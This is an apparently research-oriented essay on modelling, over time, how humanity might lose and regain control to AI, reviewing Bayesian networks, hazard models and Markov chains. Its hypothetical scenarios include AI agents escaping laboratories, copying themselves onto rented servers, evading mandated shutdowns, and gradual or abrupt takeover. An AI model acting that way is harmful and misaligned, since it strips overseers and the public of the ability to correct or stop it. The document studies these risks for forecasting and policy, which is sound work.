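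Estimates of the lead time come from large engineering projects, minus the part of the lead that the project would lose during takeoff. This reduction can determine whether the project takes over. If the monthly-doubling project keeps only half of its one-year lead, it has about 6% of world output when its rivals start to grow as fast, which is too little to take over by this calculation. RAND, the US policy research organisation, has published a report on whether early leads in artificial general intelligence would last. On one view, rivals invest and imitate, so leads erode and the only uncertainty is how fast. On the other, AI might differ from earlier technologies in ways that make a lead permanent. MTAIR's calculation can use either answer as an input, but it doesn't model a lead that shrinks because rivals respond to the leader's growth.

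The MTAIR team regard half of world output as an upper bound on the advantage a project would need. They note that Hitler gained power in Germany largely by political manipulation, and that Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquests rather than before them. A project with 6% of the world economy might therefore already be able to dominate it. The calculation also loses information about time, because it compares two durations but passes on only whether one exceeds the other. A takeover that takes ten weeks therefore counts the same as one that takes ten years.

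The team acknowledged these limits, writing that the logic of the loss-of-control section was more binary than they thought justified and that its outcomes should be less discrete. They also said that the section left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds containing both aligned and misaligned systems. They intended to develop it further.

### Pilditch's network, run once for every year

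In 2022 Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inference problems and disclaimed any expertise in AI, built a Bayesian network that produces a figure for every year. He organised its eleven true-or-false variables much like a murder case. To cause a catastrophe, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a motive (misaligned goals), the means (enough power) and an opportunity (escape from human control). Somebody also has to build it, and people's incentive to do so depends on whether they can see the danger.

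Five variables have no arrows pointing to them. Pilditch gave each a probability for 2070, taking some of them from Carlsmith's report and other published estimates, and assumed steady linear change before and after that date:

| Input | Probability in 2070 |
|---|---|
| A suitable AGI design exists | 65% |
| Building an AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| The AGI's dangerous features are hidden from its operators | 50% |
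| The operators don't understand the system they are putting it into | 40% |
| That system gives an AGI enough levers to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

The other six variables follow from tables of conditional probabilities. For example, an AGI has an 80% chance of escaping control if its operators don't understand the surrounding system and 60% if they do. The chance of misaligned goals is the same in each case. The probability of both is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 47.2%, provided a suitable design exists. If all the conditions for a dangerous AGI hold, the tables imply a 39.5% chance that people build it and catastrophe follows. Using only the central values, the risk for 2070 is

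0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.472 × 0.395 ≈ 1.6%

For each year, Pilditch ran the network 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from distributions to represent disagreement and ignorance. He reported a 1.68% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 4.32 percentage points. If these probabilities are cumulative, about three-quarters of the risk this century comes after 2070, and an estimate that stops at that year, as Carlsmith's does, would miss it.

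The model calculates each year separately, although its results form a curve. Pilditch left out effects of one year on the next, such as success in one part of the problem changing the prospects in another. He discusses warning shots as a reason operators might understand their systems better, but no simulated warning shot improves their understanding. Only the five inputs change with the date, so the chance that an AGI escapes from operators who don't understand it is 80% in both 2030 and 2100.

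Reading the curve as a cumulative probability is also a problem, because the network's output can fall over time, whereas the chance that a catastrophe has happened by a given date can't. The calculation for 2070, for example, in effect applies that year's conditions to an AGI that may have existed since 2045. Suppose governments isolate critical systems in 2071, which halves the 20% probability in the last row of the table. The network's estimate of the risk "by 2071" would then be about half its estimate "by 2070", although the new protection couldn't undo a catastrophe in 2065. The published results don't show this problem because every input rises throughout.

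Pilditch also noticed that if an AGI is certain to have been built, the network gives a 5.32% risk by 2070 whether the AGI has existed for one year or thirty. To address this, he suggested a version of the network that carries information from year to year, or one that splits into separate simulated worlds after an important event.

His existing model is still useful for seeing which inputs matter most. It also allows for shared causes. Like the storm in the flooded-basement example, operators' ignorance has two effects, raising the chances of both misaligned goals and escape.

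### Carlsmith's premises in Analytica

In 2023 members of the MTAIR project built an interactive model based on Carlsmith's report, using about 150 objects in Analytica. Users enter their own probabilities for his six premises and compare the product with his reviewers' products, whose median is 9.15%. They can also give weight to outside-view arguments, which are based on the record of similar claims, such as past predictions of catastrophe.

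Users are supposed to choose a time frame before entering their estimates, with 2070 as the default, but no formula uses the date. Someone who has 2040 in mind instead of 2070 gets the same answer unless they also change their probabilities. The model can combine a user's figures with the reviewers' as a weighted average, so a user thinking about 2040 could easily average estimates for two different deadlines without any warning.

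The model's probability distributions describe the spread of expert opinion. The developers fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers for each premise and combined the curves. In one of the resulting plots, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. The plot shows how much experts disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen, but not whether they expect it in 2030 or 2065.

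The developers found an apparent paradox in these distributions. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, adding more uncertainty about each premise lowers the median risk to about 0.75%, as if ignorance made the world safer. The mean hardly changes, and the mean is what matters for a decision based on expected outcomes. They explain this with an identity for the average of a product:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

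The last term, the covariance, is positive when x and y tend to be high together and zero when they are unrelated. In the model, the six premises are unrelated, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages.

In a model that runs over years, the covariance usually isn't zero, because the same unknown hazard affects every year. Suppose the annual hazard is either 0% or 2%, with equal probability. The cumulative risk over thirty years is then 22.7%, half of the 45.5% risk at a 2% hazard. Using the average hazard of 1% gives 26% instead. A simulation will give 22.7% if it draws a single hazard for each simulated history, and 26% if it draws a new hazard every year. Drawing a single hazard is right if the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, such as how hard alignment is.

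The model accounts for society's reaction to danger mainly by adjusting the final estimate. One of its outside-view considerations is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster they have been warned about. Allowing for this bias lowers confidence in the overall argument, but the model doesn't represent when people respond or what happens next. Participants in a workshop on the model had the same difficulty with the premise about large-scale damage. To estimate its probability, they had to average over worlds where aligned AI was already helping with defence, where warning shots had led to a strong response, and where a dangerous system appeared too suddenly for any response.

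### A race between catastrophe and safety

Another version of Carlsmith's model, entered in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, gives each step a duration as well as a probability. The durations came from a survey of people interested in AI risk. The model simulates which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, some other catastrophe, or a complete solution to alignment. The first outcome to occur prevents the others, which makes them competing risks in the terminology of survival analysis.

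Adding the race reduced the estimated risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. This is the most direct evidence in any of these models that the treatment of time can change the headline number. The estimate was bound to fall or stay the same, because adding competing outcomes can't make any one outcome more likely to happen first. The size of the change depends on the survey and on a strong assumption that alignment is solved in one step and stays solved. A model in which a partial safety success encouraged developers to hurry might give a higher risk instead. All three outcomes are also absorbing states, so no simulated history includes humans losing control and recovering it.

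### Copying the graph for each period

Pilditch's suggestion of carrying information from year to year would turn his model into a dynamic Bayesian network, which is "unrolled" into one copy of the graph for each period. Within a single copy, AI's dominance of politics and its dominance of the economy can't depend on each other, because calculating either would require knowing the other first. With a copy for each year, each form of dominance can depend on the other's value the year before.

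Suppose that AI dominance of the economy and AI dominance of politics each have a 10% chance of beginning in any year, rising to 30% if the other existed the year before, and that neither ever ends. After ten years, the chance that AI dominates both is 73%. If the model left out this feedback and used 10% throughout, the chance would be 42%. To let humans regain influence, a modeller would replace the assumption that dominance never ends with a probability of recovery from each kind, perhaps a lower one when AI dominates both.

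The main drawback of unrolling is the number of probabilities someone has to supply. A yes-or-no variable with k arrows pointing to it needs 2ᵏ of them, one for each combination of causes, so each extra arrow doubles the number. Pilditch's network needs 73. The next table shows what happens if a modeller unrolls it from 2030 to 2070 and lets the probabilities change every year.

| What each variable depends on from the year before | Probabilities for each later year | Total, 2030 to 2070 |
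|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a snapshot series) | 73 | 2,993 |
| Its own value | 146 | 5,913 |
| Its own value, and whether there was a warning incident | 292 | 11,753 |
| All eleven variables | 149,504 | about 6 million |

The third row doesn't include the probabilities of the incidents themselves.

These counts exaggerate the work required. More than half of Pilditch's 73 probabilities must be zero, because an AGI can't destroy anything before it is built, and only about 30 require judgement. A modeller can also assume that the same tables apply every year, which reduces the total in the second row to 219, or use a straight line for each input, as Pilditch did. Most variables don't need an arrow from every other variable. But each of these simplifications is an assumption about how the world changes over time. For example, using the same table every year implies that institutions respond no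 better to their fifth incident than to their first, unless the graph has a variable for what they have learned.

Equations with feedback can describe the same processes with fewer numbers, at the price of assuming a particular form for the relationship.

### Automated extraction and the models of 2025 and 2026

Automation could make large graphs less work to build. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. It extracts the claims and the relationships between them, then adds probabilities. Meyer tested it on Carlsmith's report, among other texts, and says it reduced weeks of manual work to minutes.

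AMTAIR doesn't add a model of control over time. Its output is an ordinary Bayesian network, so a text with one deadline produces a graph with one deadline. In the thesis chapter *Discussion*, Meyer lists "temporal dynamics" among possible improvements and considers the objection that such networks lose feedback loops. He answers that all models simplify, and that other tools, such as simulations of interacting agents, can cover what these networks leave out. He also wants the software to detect circular arguments and report them as errors. That makes sense when a claim supports itself, but a text that correctly describes economic and political power reinforcing each other would produce the same kind of loop. In that case, the software should unroll the loop into successive time steps.

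*From Prototype to Platform*, a roadmap for the project, mentions a "temporal dimension", but this refers to tracking how arguments change between versions of papers. Dates in the source texts are also hard to extract. In the *Bucknall Case Study*, people converting a paper on near-term AI into a graph by hand found that it did not always separate present effects from future possibilities, so they had to decide how to model each. A network that mixes the two may treat something already happening and something that might happen in 2050 as simultaneous causes.

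Meyer also proposes connecting the networks to prediction markets, so that their probabilities update as news arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also recommends Bayesian methods because modellers can revise expert estimates as they test AI systems and observe new behaviour. This updating is valuable, but it does not model how the world changes. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in 2030. Modellers could update a network by treating the escape as evidence that containment was weaker than people thought. A time-resolved model would also need variables for the escape's direct effects on 2031, such as whether the agent is still at large and whether governments have passed emergency laws, and a network can lack these variables even if it is updated every day.

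The problem was still open in September 2026. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They conclude that current methods can't accommodate the number of variables in AI risk or the dynamic interactions between them. They value Bayesian networks for making causes explicit and combining different kinds of evidence, but say that as the networks grow, it becomes hard to run the calculations and assign the probabilities. Experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities even for static networks. An unrolled network would require harder judgements, such as the chance that regulators notice a failure in 2037 given that they missed a similar one in 2036.

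## Defining the states of human control

A model that tracks human control over time needs a variable for it that has a value in every period. Before writing equations, the modeller has to decide whose control the variable describes, what they control, and whether the variable takes a few discrete values or varies continuously.

### Whose control, and over what

Chin and colleagues distinguish control by individuals, by coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and by humanity as a whole. What counts as a loss of control depends on which of these is meant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies individuals talking to AI chatbots. A person is "situationally disempowered" if they come away with a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Deferring to the AI doesn't count by itself.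 Millions of people could be disempowered in this sense while their governments kept full control of every AI system they use.

"Humanity" is ambiguous too. If a dictator rules through obedient AI systems, a human controls everything, but almost everyone else has lost their influence. This would count as human control in a model of AI takeover and as a loss in a model of citizens' influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that the existing debate often concentrates on AI giving power to a small group of people, and they add the possibility that power passes to AI systems at the expense of humans in general.

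The modeller also has to decide whether people are in control when they get what they want without doing anything. Chin and colleagues think they aren't. They call a goal that people would achieve through inaction a foregone conclusion, so on their definition humanity doesn't control the sunrise. By the same reasoning, people don't control their food supply if automated farms keep them well fed no matter what they decide.

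### Four states with entry and exit tests

A modeller could test whether the general public has control, acting through elections, courts, markets and other institutions, by using a fixed list of ten consequential decisions. These might include who heads the government, what the armed forces may attack, who gets electricity in a shortage, and whether a widely used AI system keeps running. For each decision, the modeller would ask whether the public could reverse the current arrangement within a year, without unbearable losses, if most people wanted to.

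This is close to what Sienicki and Sienicki call meaningful agency. It requires people to have a practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, but not to supervise every action or understand every component. The condition about harm matters because people may be able to switch off the AI that runs their hospitals, but not without killing patients.

The list gives four states. The cut-offs are illustrative.

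| State | Entry test | Exit test |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | The public could reverse at least nine of the ten decisions | It could reverse eight or fewer |
| Contested control | It could reverse between four and eight | It could reverse nine or more, or three or fewer |
| Control lost but recoverable | It could reverse three or fewer, but has a realistic way to regain the rest | It regains a fourth, or the last realistic way back closes |
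| Permanent loss | It could reverse three or fewer, and has no realistic way back now or later | None. If the public does regain control, the modeller reclassifies the whole period as recoverable |

An apparent recovery should count only if it lasts for some months, because a rogue system might stop acting and later resume. Once the recovery has lasted that long, the modeller can date it from its first day.

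Abilities that nobody uses are hard to assess. Barrett and colleagues describe a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. After a passive loss, people may still have the formal power to overrule the system. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of human dependence on AI, recommends "fire drills" in which people practise working without AI. The drills are meant to preserve skills, but they would also give modellers evidence of whether people can still manage without AI. A public body that hasn't overruled its AI system for five years, even in a drill, shouldn't pass the test for human control just because it has the legal power to do so.

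Stix and colleagues instead sort events by severity and persistence. "Deviation" covers harms too small or brief to matter for national preparedness. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. This scheme works well for planning, where officials compare whole scenarios. It is less useful in a time-resolved model, which needs a state for the second week of an event, when nobody knows how long the event will persist.

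### An abrupt case and a gradual case

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, each with its own pathway from hazard to harm. The four states can describe both, but the dates of transitions between states are much clearer when the loss is sudden.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, described an abrupt case in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). A laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build and deploy their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The only way to oppose an unaligned agent would be to use another one.

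In a hypothetical timeline, the laboratory finishes its agent in January 2035, and a rival deploys a similar one in June. The public can still reverse all ten decisions until June, but only six by September and two by the following March. The public therefore moves from effective to contested control in the summer of 2035. In March 2036 it skips the recoverable state and enters permanent loss because it has no realistic way to regain control.

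Kulveit and colleagues describe the gradual case, in which humans lose control even without a sudden advance in AI or any plotting by AI systems. In their account, companies, governments and individuals follow their own incentives, and human labour loses its value as AI becomes a cheaper substitute. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to overtake, which speeds up the replacement. Governments need fewer soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order.

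Suppose the public can reverse all ten decisions in 2030. In 2038 voters elect a government that promises to let human judges hear welfare appeals, but it finds that too few people still know how. Similar failures elsewhere reduce the number of decisions the public can reverse to eight, and control becomes contested. The number falls to three in 2050, when control is lost. The loss might go unnoticed that year, because elections still take place on schedule and most people may be richer than before.

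When human control declines slowly, the date of its loss depends heavily on the cut-off. For example, if the share of decisions the public could reverse fell steadily from 100% to 20% over forty years, moving the cut-off for "lost" from 40% to 30% would delay the loss by five years. If the same fall took a week, the change would delay it by less than a day.

Petr Jedlička doubts that the decline would be so smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight back, so the path could branch, reverse or jump. People who expect to lose control might also act in ways that help cause the loss, as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run that ruins a bank.

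Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider people using one institution to restrain another, and argue that this can backfire. They also expect AI-equipped security forces to become good at predicting and preventing unrest, which suggests that resistance would work best early, while governments still depend on people. Jedlička gives historical analogies but no estimate of how often resistance succeeds. His argument is still a good reason to allow movement in both directions between the first three states and to avoid making decline inevitable in the model.

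A gradual decline can also end abruptly. In an online reply to a reader, one of Kulveit's team wrote that they are interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely, and that the paper hadn't developed this connection much. A model can represent this connection by making a sudden loss of control more probable when control is already contested.

### Why permanence is hard to code

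A modeller can't code a loss as permanent from present conditions alone, because permanence is a claim about every later time. Extinction is the one clear exception. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two societies could suffer similar losses and differ only in whether they still have a way to restore what they lost.

Waiting helps less than it might seem. Suppose a modeller thinks that a new loss of control has a 20% chance of being permanent, and that recoverable losses have a 10% chance of ending each year. After ten years without recovery, the probability that the loss is permanent is

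0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 42%

Suppose a loss of control starts with a 20% probability of being permanent, and recoverable losses have a 10% chance of ending each year. If the loss lasts thirty years, the probability that it is permanent rises to 86%. But if recoverable losses have a 1% chance of ending each year, the probability rises only to 25%. The length of a loss is good evidence of permanence only if recoveries are usually quick, and nobody has data on how long humanity takes to recover from losing control to AI. It would be more honest to track the probability of permanence throughout the model than to label the loss permanent on a particular date.

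A further difficulty is that the point of no return may come years before AI systems visibly run the world. Kokotajlo thinks that people planning their careers around AI risk should care about this earlier point. In the abrupt case above, it came in January 2035, when the public could still reverse all ten decisions. He also describes a gradual version, in which many narrow AI systems drive economic growth and their profits create too much opposition to slowing down. In a third example, AI-powered persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously, although AI isn't very capable at anything else.

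The final consequences of losing control could come years later. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who in 2024 gave about a 40% chance that humanity would cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. A model that recorded only the deaths would date the catastrophe about ten years after the loss of control that caused it.

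Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day on which "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk. Taken literally, this would also include a day on which the problem had been solved, since there would be little risk left to reduce. A definition based on the best available outcome avoids this:

point of no return = the earliest t at which max P(no permanent loss | state at t, action) < ε

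The maximum is over everything that a specified group could realistically do from time t onwards, and ε is a small probability such as 1%. The date of the point of no return therefore depends on the group and its options. For example, several governments acting together might still be able to stop an AI system that its developer no longer can. If the governments' willingness to cooperate changes over time, the modeller has to decide whether cooperation counts as realistic in years when they refuse.

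The point of no return can fall within any of the first three states, so it should not be a fifth state. It is better to calculate it from the finished model by estimating, for each year, how much the best available response could still achieve. Kokotajlo accepts that influence might fade over several years. If it does, the calculated probability declines gradually, and the whole curve is more informative than the date when it crosses 1%.

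Disempowerment can also become irreversible without people losing any more ability. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which institutions can't rebuild lost human expertise by normal means, because rebuilding would take so much sustained investment that AI would always look like a better use of the money. The threshold depends on the pace of AI progress, the depth of delegation and the distribution of the losses across institutions.

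Suppose a country keeps 40% of the judges it would need to run its courts without AI. In 2035, it could rebuild the profession from as few as 30%. By 2045, the law has become so complicated that rebuilding would require at least 50%, so the country has crossed the threshold without losing any judges. A modeller therefore has to test in every period whether humans have a realistic way to regain control, even if nothing about the humans has changed.

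The idea is more useful than the equations behind it, because human capacity in Sahoo's main equation can fall or stay level but never rise. The model therefore assumes irreversibility without explaining it.

*The enrichment paradox* models recovery as possible but extremely slow. Once AI passes a critical level of capability in the model, human skill collapses, and a society that delegates for ten years needs centuries of practice without AI to regain it. The paper presents this asymmetry as a prediction for others to test. Losing a skill isn't the same as losing influence, since people who can't make their own medicines can still regulate the companies that do. But the result raises the question of whether a loss that takes 300 years to reverse is permanent. In a model that ends in 2100, the answer doesn't affect how long humans go without control, but it matters a great deal to anyone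 concerned with humanity's whole future. The modeller should state a limit, such as "no realistic way back within a century", and report the result as a loss lasting at least that long.

### Discrete states or a continuous index

Discrete states are easy to explain and need relatively few probabilities, but they can obscure large changes in control within a state. In the gradual case, the public's total falls from eight decisions to four without any change of state, so a policy that kept it at seven would appear to achieve nothing.

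A continuous index would show the difference. Sienicki and Sienicki use one that runs from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence). They present it as conceptual shorthand, not a calibrated scale, and acknowledge that it doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions can still be contested.

A serious weakness of the index is that the same score can describe very different losses of control. Two countries might both score 0.7 on the list of ten decisions, one because the public has lost its say over railways, broadcasting and farm subsidies, and the other because it has lost its say over elections, the courts and the army. The second country is in much greater danger of permanent loss, because people would use elections, the courts and the army to win back everything else. A score of 0.7 could also mean that everyone has lost some influence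 or that 30% of people have lost all of it.

One reply is to keep a separate index for each domain. Kulveit and colleagues recommend separate measures of human influence over the economy, culture and politics, and others for narrower systems such as research and education. Their argument also shows why separate indices are better than an average. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and shares the money among citizens who have lost their jobs. The citizens have more to spend, so their economic influence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But the government now depends less on their taxes and they depend more on its payments, so their political influence falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The average stays at 0.5 and doesn't show either change.

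The example also shows that the indices can't evolve independently, and linking them makes the model larger. Three domains with four states each have 64 possible combinations. Separate domains don't show which people have lost influence unless the modeller also divides the population into groups, and using three groups raises the number of combinations to 262,144. For most purposes it is probably enough to track three domains and add groups only where one is likely to lose influence much earlier than the others.

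Any index also needs a baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives an unusually precise one for a person who relies on an AI adviser:

disempowerment at time t = what the person could have attained alone at the start − what they can expect to attain now

Both terms use the person's original preferences. The calculation gives credit for a benevolent adviser, which can offset a decline in what the person could get without help. A comfortable but dependent person might therefore score well, whereas Chin and colleagues would ask whether that person's choices still made any difference. The paper leaves out cases in which the adviser changes what the person wants, although Sharma and colleagues include inauthentic value judgements among the harms they look for.

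Even a good index can't replace the state of permanent loss, because a score of 0.05 doesn't show whether it could rise again. A practical compromise is to let each domain's index vary continuously, derive the first three states from these indices, and keep permanent loss as a separate state with its own probability of entry. The formulas for moving between states can then depend on the indices.

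### The same history under two definitions

The choice of definition can matter more than any of the probabilities. The next table applies the four states to one invented history under two definitions. The first concerns whether operators can direct, modify and shut down their AI systems, and the second uses the public's list of ten decisions.

| What happens | Operators' control over AI systems | The public's influence over society |
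|---|---|---|
| 2031: An AI agent copies itself onto rented servers, and engineers take six weeks to remove it. Courts, elections and food supplies carry on | Lost but recoverable for six weeks, then effective | Effective |
| 2036: Ministries and companies have handed many decisions to AI systems that obey their operators. The public could reverse seven of the ten | Effective | Contested |
| 2042: The public could reverse only three | Effective | Lost but recoverable |
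| 2049: Mass protests force a new constitution, and the public regains three more decisions. Some AI systems evade the shutdowns that it requires | Contested | Contested |

Humans lose control for six weeks in 2031 under the first definition and for seven years, starting in 2042, under the second. In 2045 operators have effective control and the public has almost none, so whether this history adds to the probability that "humans lack control in 2045" depends only on the definition. The 2049 reforms are a recovery under the second definition but a deterioration under the first. Two teams could therefore agree on every event in the table and still recommend opposite policies, with one trying to prevent a repeat of the 2031 loss of control and the other trying to bring the 2049 reforms forward.

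## Choosing equations for how control is lost and regained

After defining the states of human control, a modeller has to choose a rule for how control changes from one period to the next. The simplest rule is a single hazard that varies over time. More complex rules can represent competing causes, recovery and feedback, but they require more numerical inputs, and some assume an answer to whether loss of control is permanent, which then looks like a result of the model.

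### A single hazard that changes over time

Economists who study growth and catastrophe mostly use one hazard and make it depend on the state of the economy. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Their equations start at AI takeover, the moment when AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. Takeover is time zero in the model, not an outcome that it predicts. The chance of getting that far comes from a separate static calculation with four probabilities:

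p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ that an AI with good initial goals can't correct them later.

After takeover, the extinction hazard m(t) determines the chance M(t) that humanity is still alive, by the usual exponential formula. In one version the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

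m(t) = ε log C(t)

C(t) is consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and ε measures how dangerous growth is. If C starts at 1 and grows at rate g, the hazard in year t is εgt and the expected time to extinction is √(π/(2εg)). With ε = 0.001, that time is 177 years at 5% annual growth and 72 years at 30%.

Another version has a ceiling:

m(t) = m̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1)))

As consumption grows, the hazard approaches m̄ at a speed set by ζ. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a moderately risk-averse planner who discounts the future at 3% a year would refuse transformative AI that brought 30% growth if m̄ were above about 0.009% a year.

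These equations can represent danger that builds up unnoticed as an AI-run economy grows. They can't represent humans losing control, which has already happened in the model, or regaining it, which Growiec and Prettner rule out because they expect AI capabilities to keep outgrowing human ones. In one of their scenarios, though, the AI that runs the world stops working, and people have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level of technology. Humans would regain control but suffer terribly, and the paper gives no equation for this.

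In an earlier growth model, humans are still in charge and can pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard δ as

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of potential consumption that people actually consume, and δ̄ sets the scale. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to each. Actual consumption is A times x, and whatever people give up makes them safer. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people halve x instead, they consume as much as before and the hazard falls by half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a society will choose enough safety to bring the hazard down eventually, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

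The outcome in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is closer to disempowerment. It is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with a monthly hazard of

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] e^(−S)

F is AI capability, which runs from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks), and Ḟ is how fast it rises. The function h gives the "state hazard" of using systems of that capability for a month, and k gives the "step hazard" of each advance to a stronger system. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

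Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. They come largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers go from one milestone to the other at full speed in 18 months. On Gan's assumptions, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over that period, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would lower the 75% to 40%, the group's figure for a regulated path.

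The two approaches seem to disagree about whether slowing down is safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard depends only on technology, so slower progress means more years in each dangerous stage. According to the abstract of their 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. In Gan's model, by contrast, a pause helps because safety knowledge grows while capability stands still.

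An example in the 2024 version shows where the difference comes from. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², so safety improves over time regardless of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e⁻², or 13.5%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Whether a pause helps therefore depends largely on whether the modeller assumes that safety comes from time or from technology.

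All of these models can show how policy shifts risk between years, but they stop at the first catastrophe and so leave out recovery.

### Several ways to lose control

Humans could lose control for good through a sudden takeover or a gradual handover, and a modeller may want separate figures for each. In a competing-risks model each cause j has its own hazard hⱼ, and whichever strikes first ends the history. The chance that nothing has happened by time t depends on the sum of the hazards:

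S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + … + hₘ(u)] du)

The chance that cause j has struck first by time t is

Fⱼ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ hⱼ(u) S(u) du

In the integral, S(u) is the probability that none of the m events has happened by time u, and hⱼ(u) is the rate at which event j happens at time u, given that none has happened before.

Suppose sudden takeover has a constant rate of 1% a year and gradual loss of control has a constant rate of 2%. Over thirty years, the chance of a sudden takeover is 19.8% and the chance of a gradual loss is 39.6%, for a total of 59.3%. If a new safeguard makes sudden takeover impossible, the total falls to 45.1%. The total falls by 14 percentage points rather than 20 because, in some cases where a sudden takeover would have happened, control is now lost gradually instead.

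The calculation assumes that the safeguard leaves the hazard of gradual loss unchanged, but people who no longer fear a sudden takeover could hand over authority faster, raising that hazard. Records of which event came first aren't enough alone to test the assumption, because nobody observes when the other event would have happened.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, comes close to a competing-risks model, with one hazard for the AI programme of a leading country and another for its rival's. The two are connected, because the follower copies from the leader:

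Ḟ_B = own research + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the fraction of the gap between them that copying closes each month. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from copying.

This connection changes whether some policies appear to reduce risk. A cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe, but raises the probability that somebody does. The cap slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. In a model of the leader alone, the cap would look like an improvement. The result depends on assumed figures, including that safety research is half as productive in the follower's country.

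Competing-risks models can therefore show which cause matters most and what happens when policy acts on one of them, but like single-hazard models, they cannot represent recovery.

### Moving between states

A multi-state Markov chain allows recovery. In each period the system is in one of several states, and a table of probabilities, called the transition matrix, governs where it goes next. The smallest useful version for human control merges effective and contested control into one state:

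| From | To: in control | To: lost but recoverable | To: lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| In control | 1 − a | a | 0 |
| Lost but recoverable | r | 1 − r − p | p |
| Lost for good | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The onset probability a is the yearly chance of losing control. The recovery rate r is the yearly chance of regaining it, and the permanence rate p is the yearly chance that the last realistic way to regain control disappears. The bottom row of the matrix makes permanent loss an absorbing state. Multiplying this year's state probabilities by the matrix gives next year's, and multiplying n times gives the probabilities n years ahead.

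The chance that a given loss becomes permanent follows from a short argument. Call it q. Over the next year the loss becomes permanent with probability p, ends with probability r, or otherwise leaves humans exactly where they were, with the same chance q as before. So

q = p + (1 − r − p)q, which gives q = p / (r + p)

If recovery is four times as likely as permanence in any year, one loss in five becomes permanent. When losses are rare and short, the yearly hazard of permanent loss is then roughly

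h ≈ a × p / (r + p)

and the chance of permanent loss within n years is about 1 − exp(−hn). This slightly overstates the risk, because humans can't lose control again while they are without it, and each loss takes time to become permanent. For humans who start in control, the exact figure is

1 − [(1 − λ₂)λ₁ⁿ − (1 − λ₁)λ₂ⁿ] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are 1 − ½[(a + r + p) ∓ √((a + r + p)² − 4ap)], with the minus sign for λ₁.

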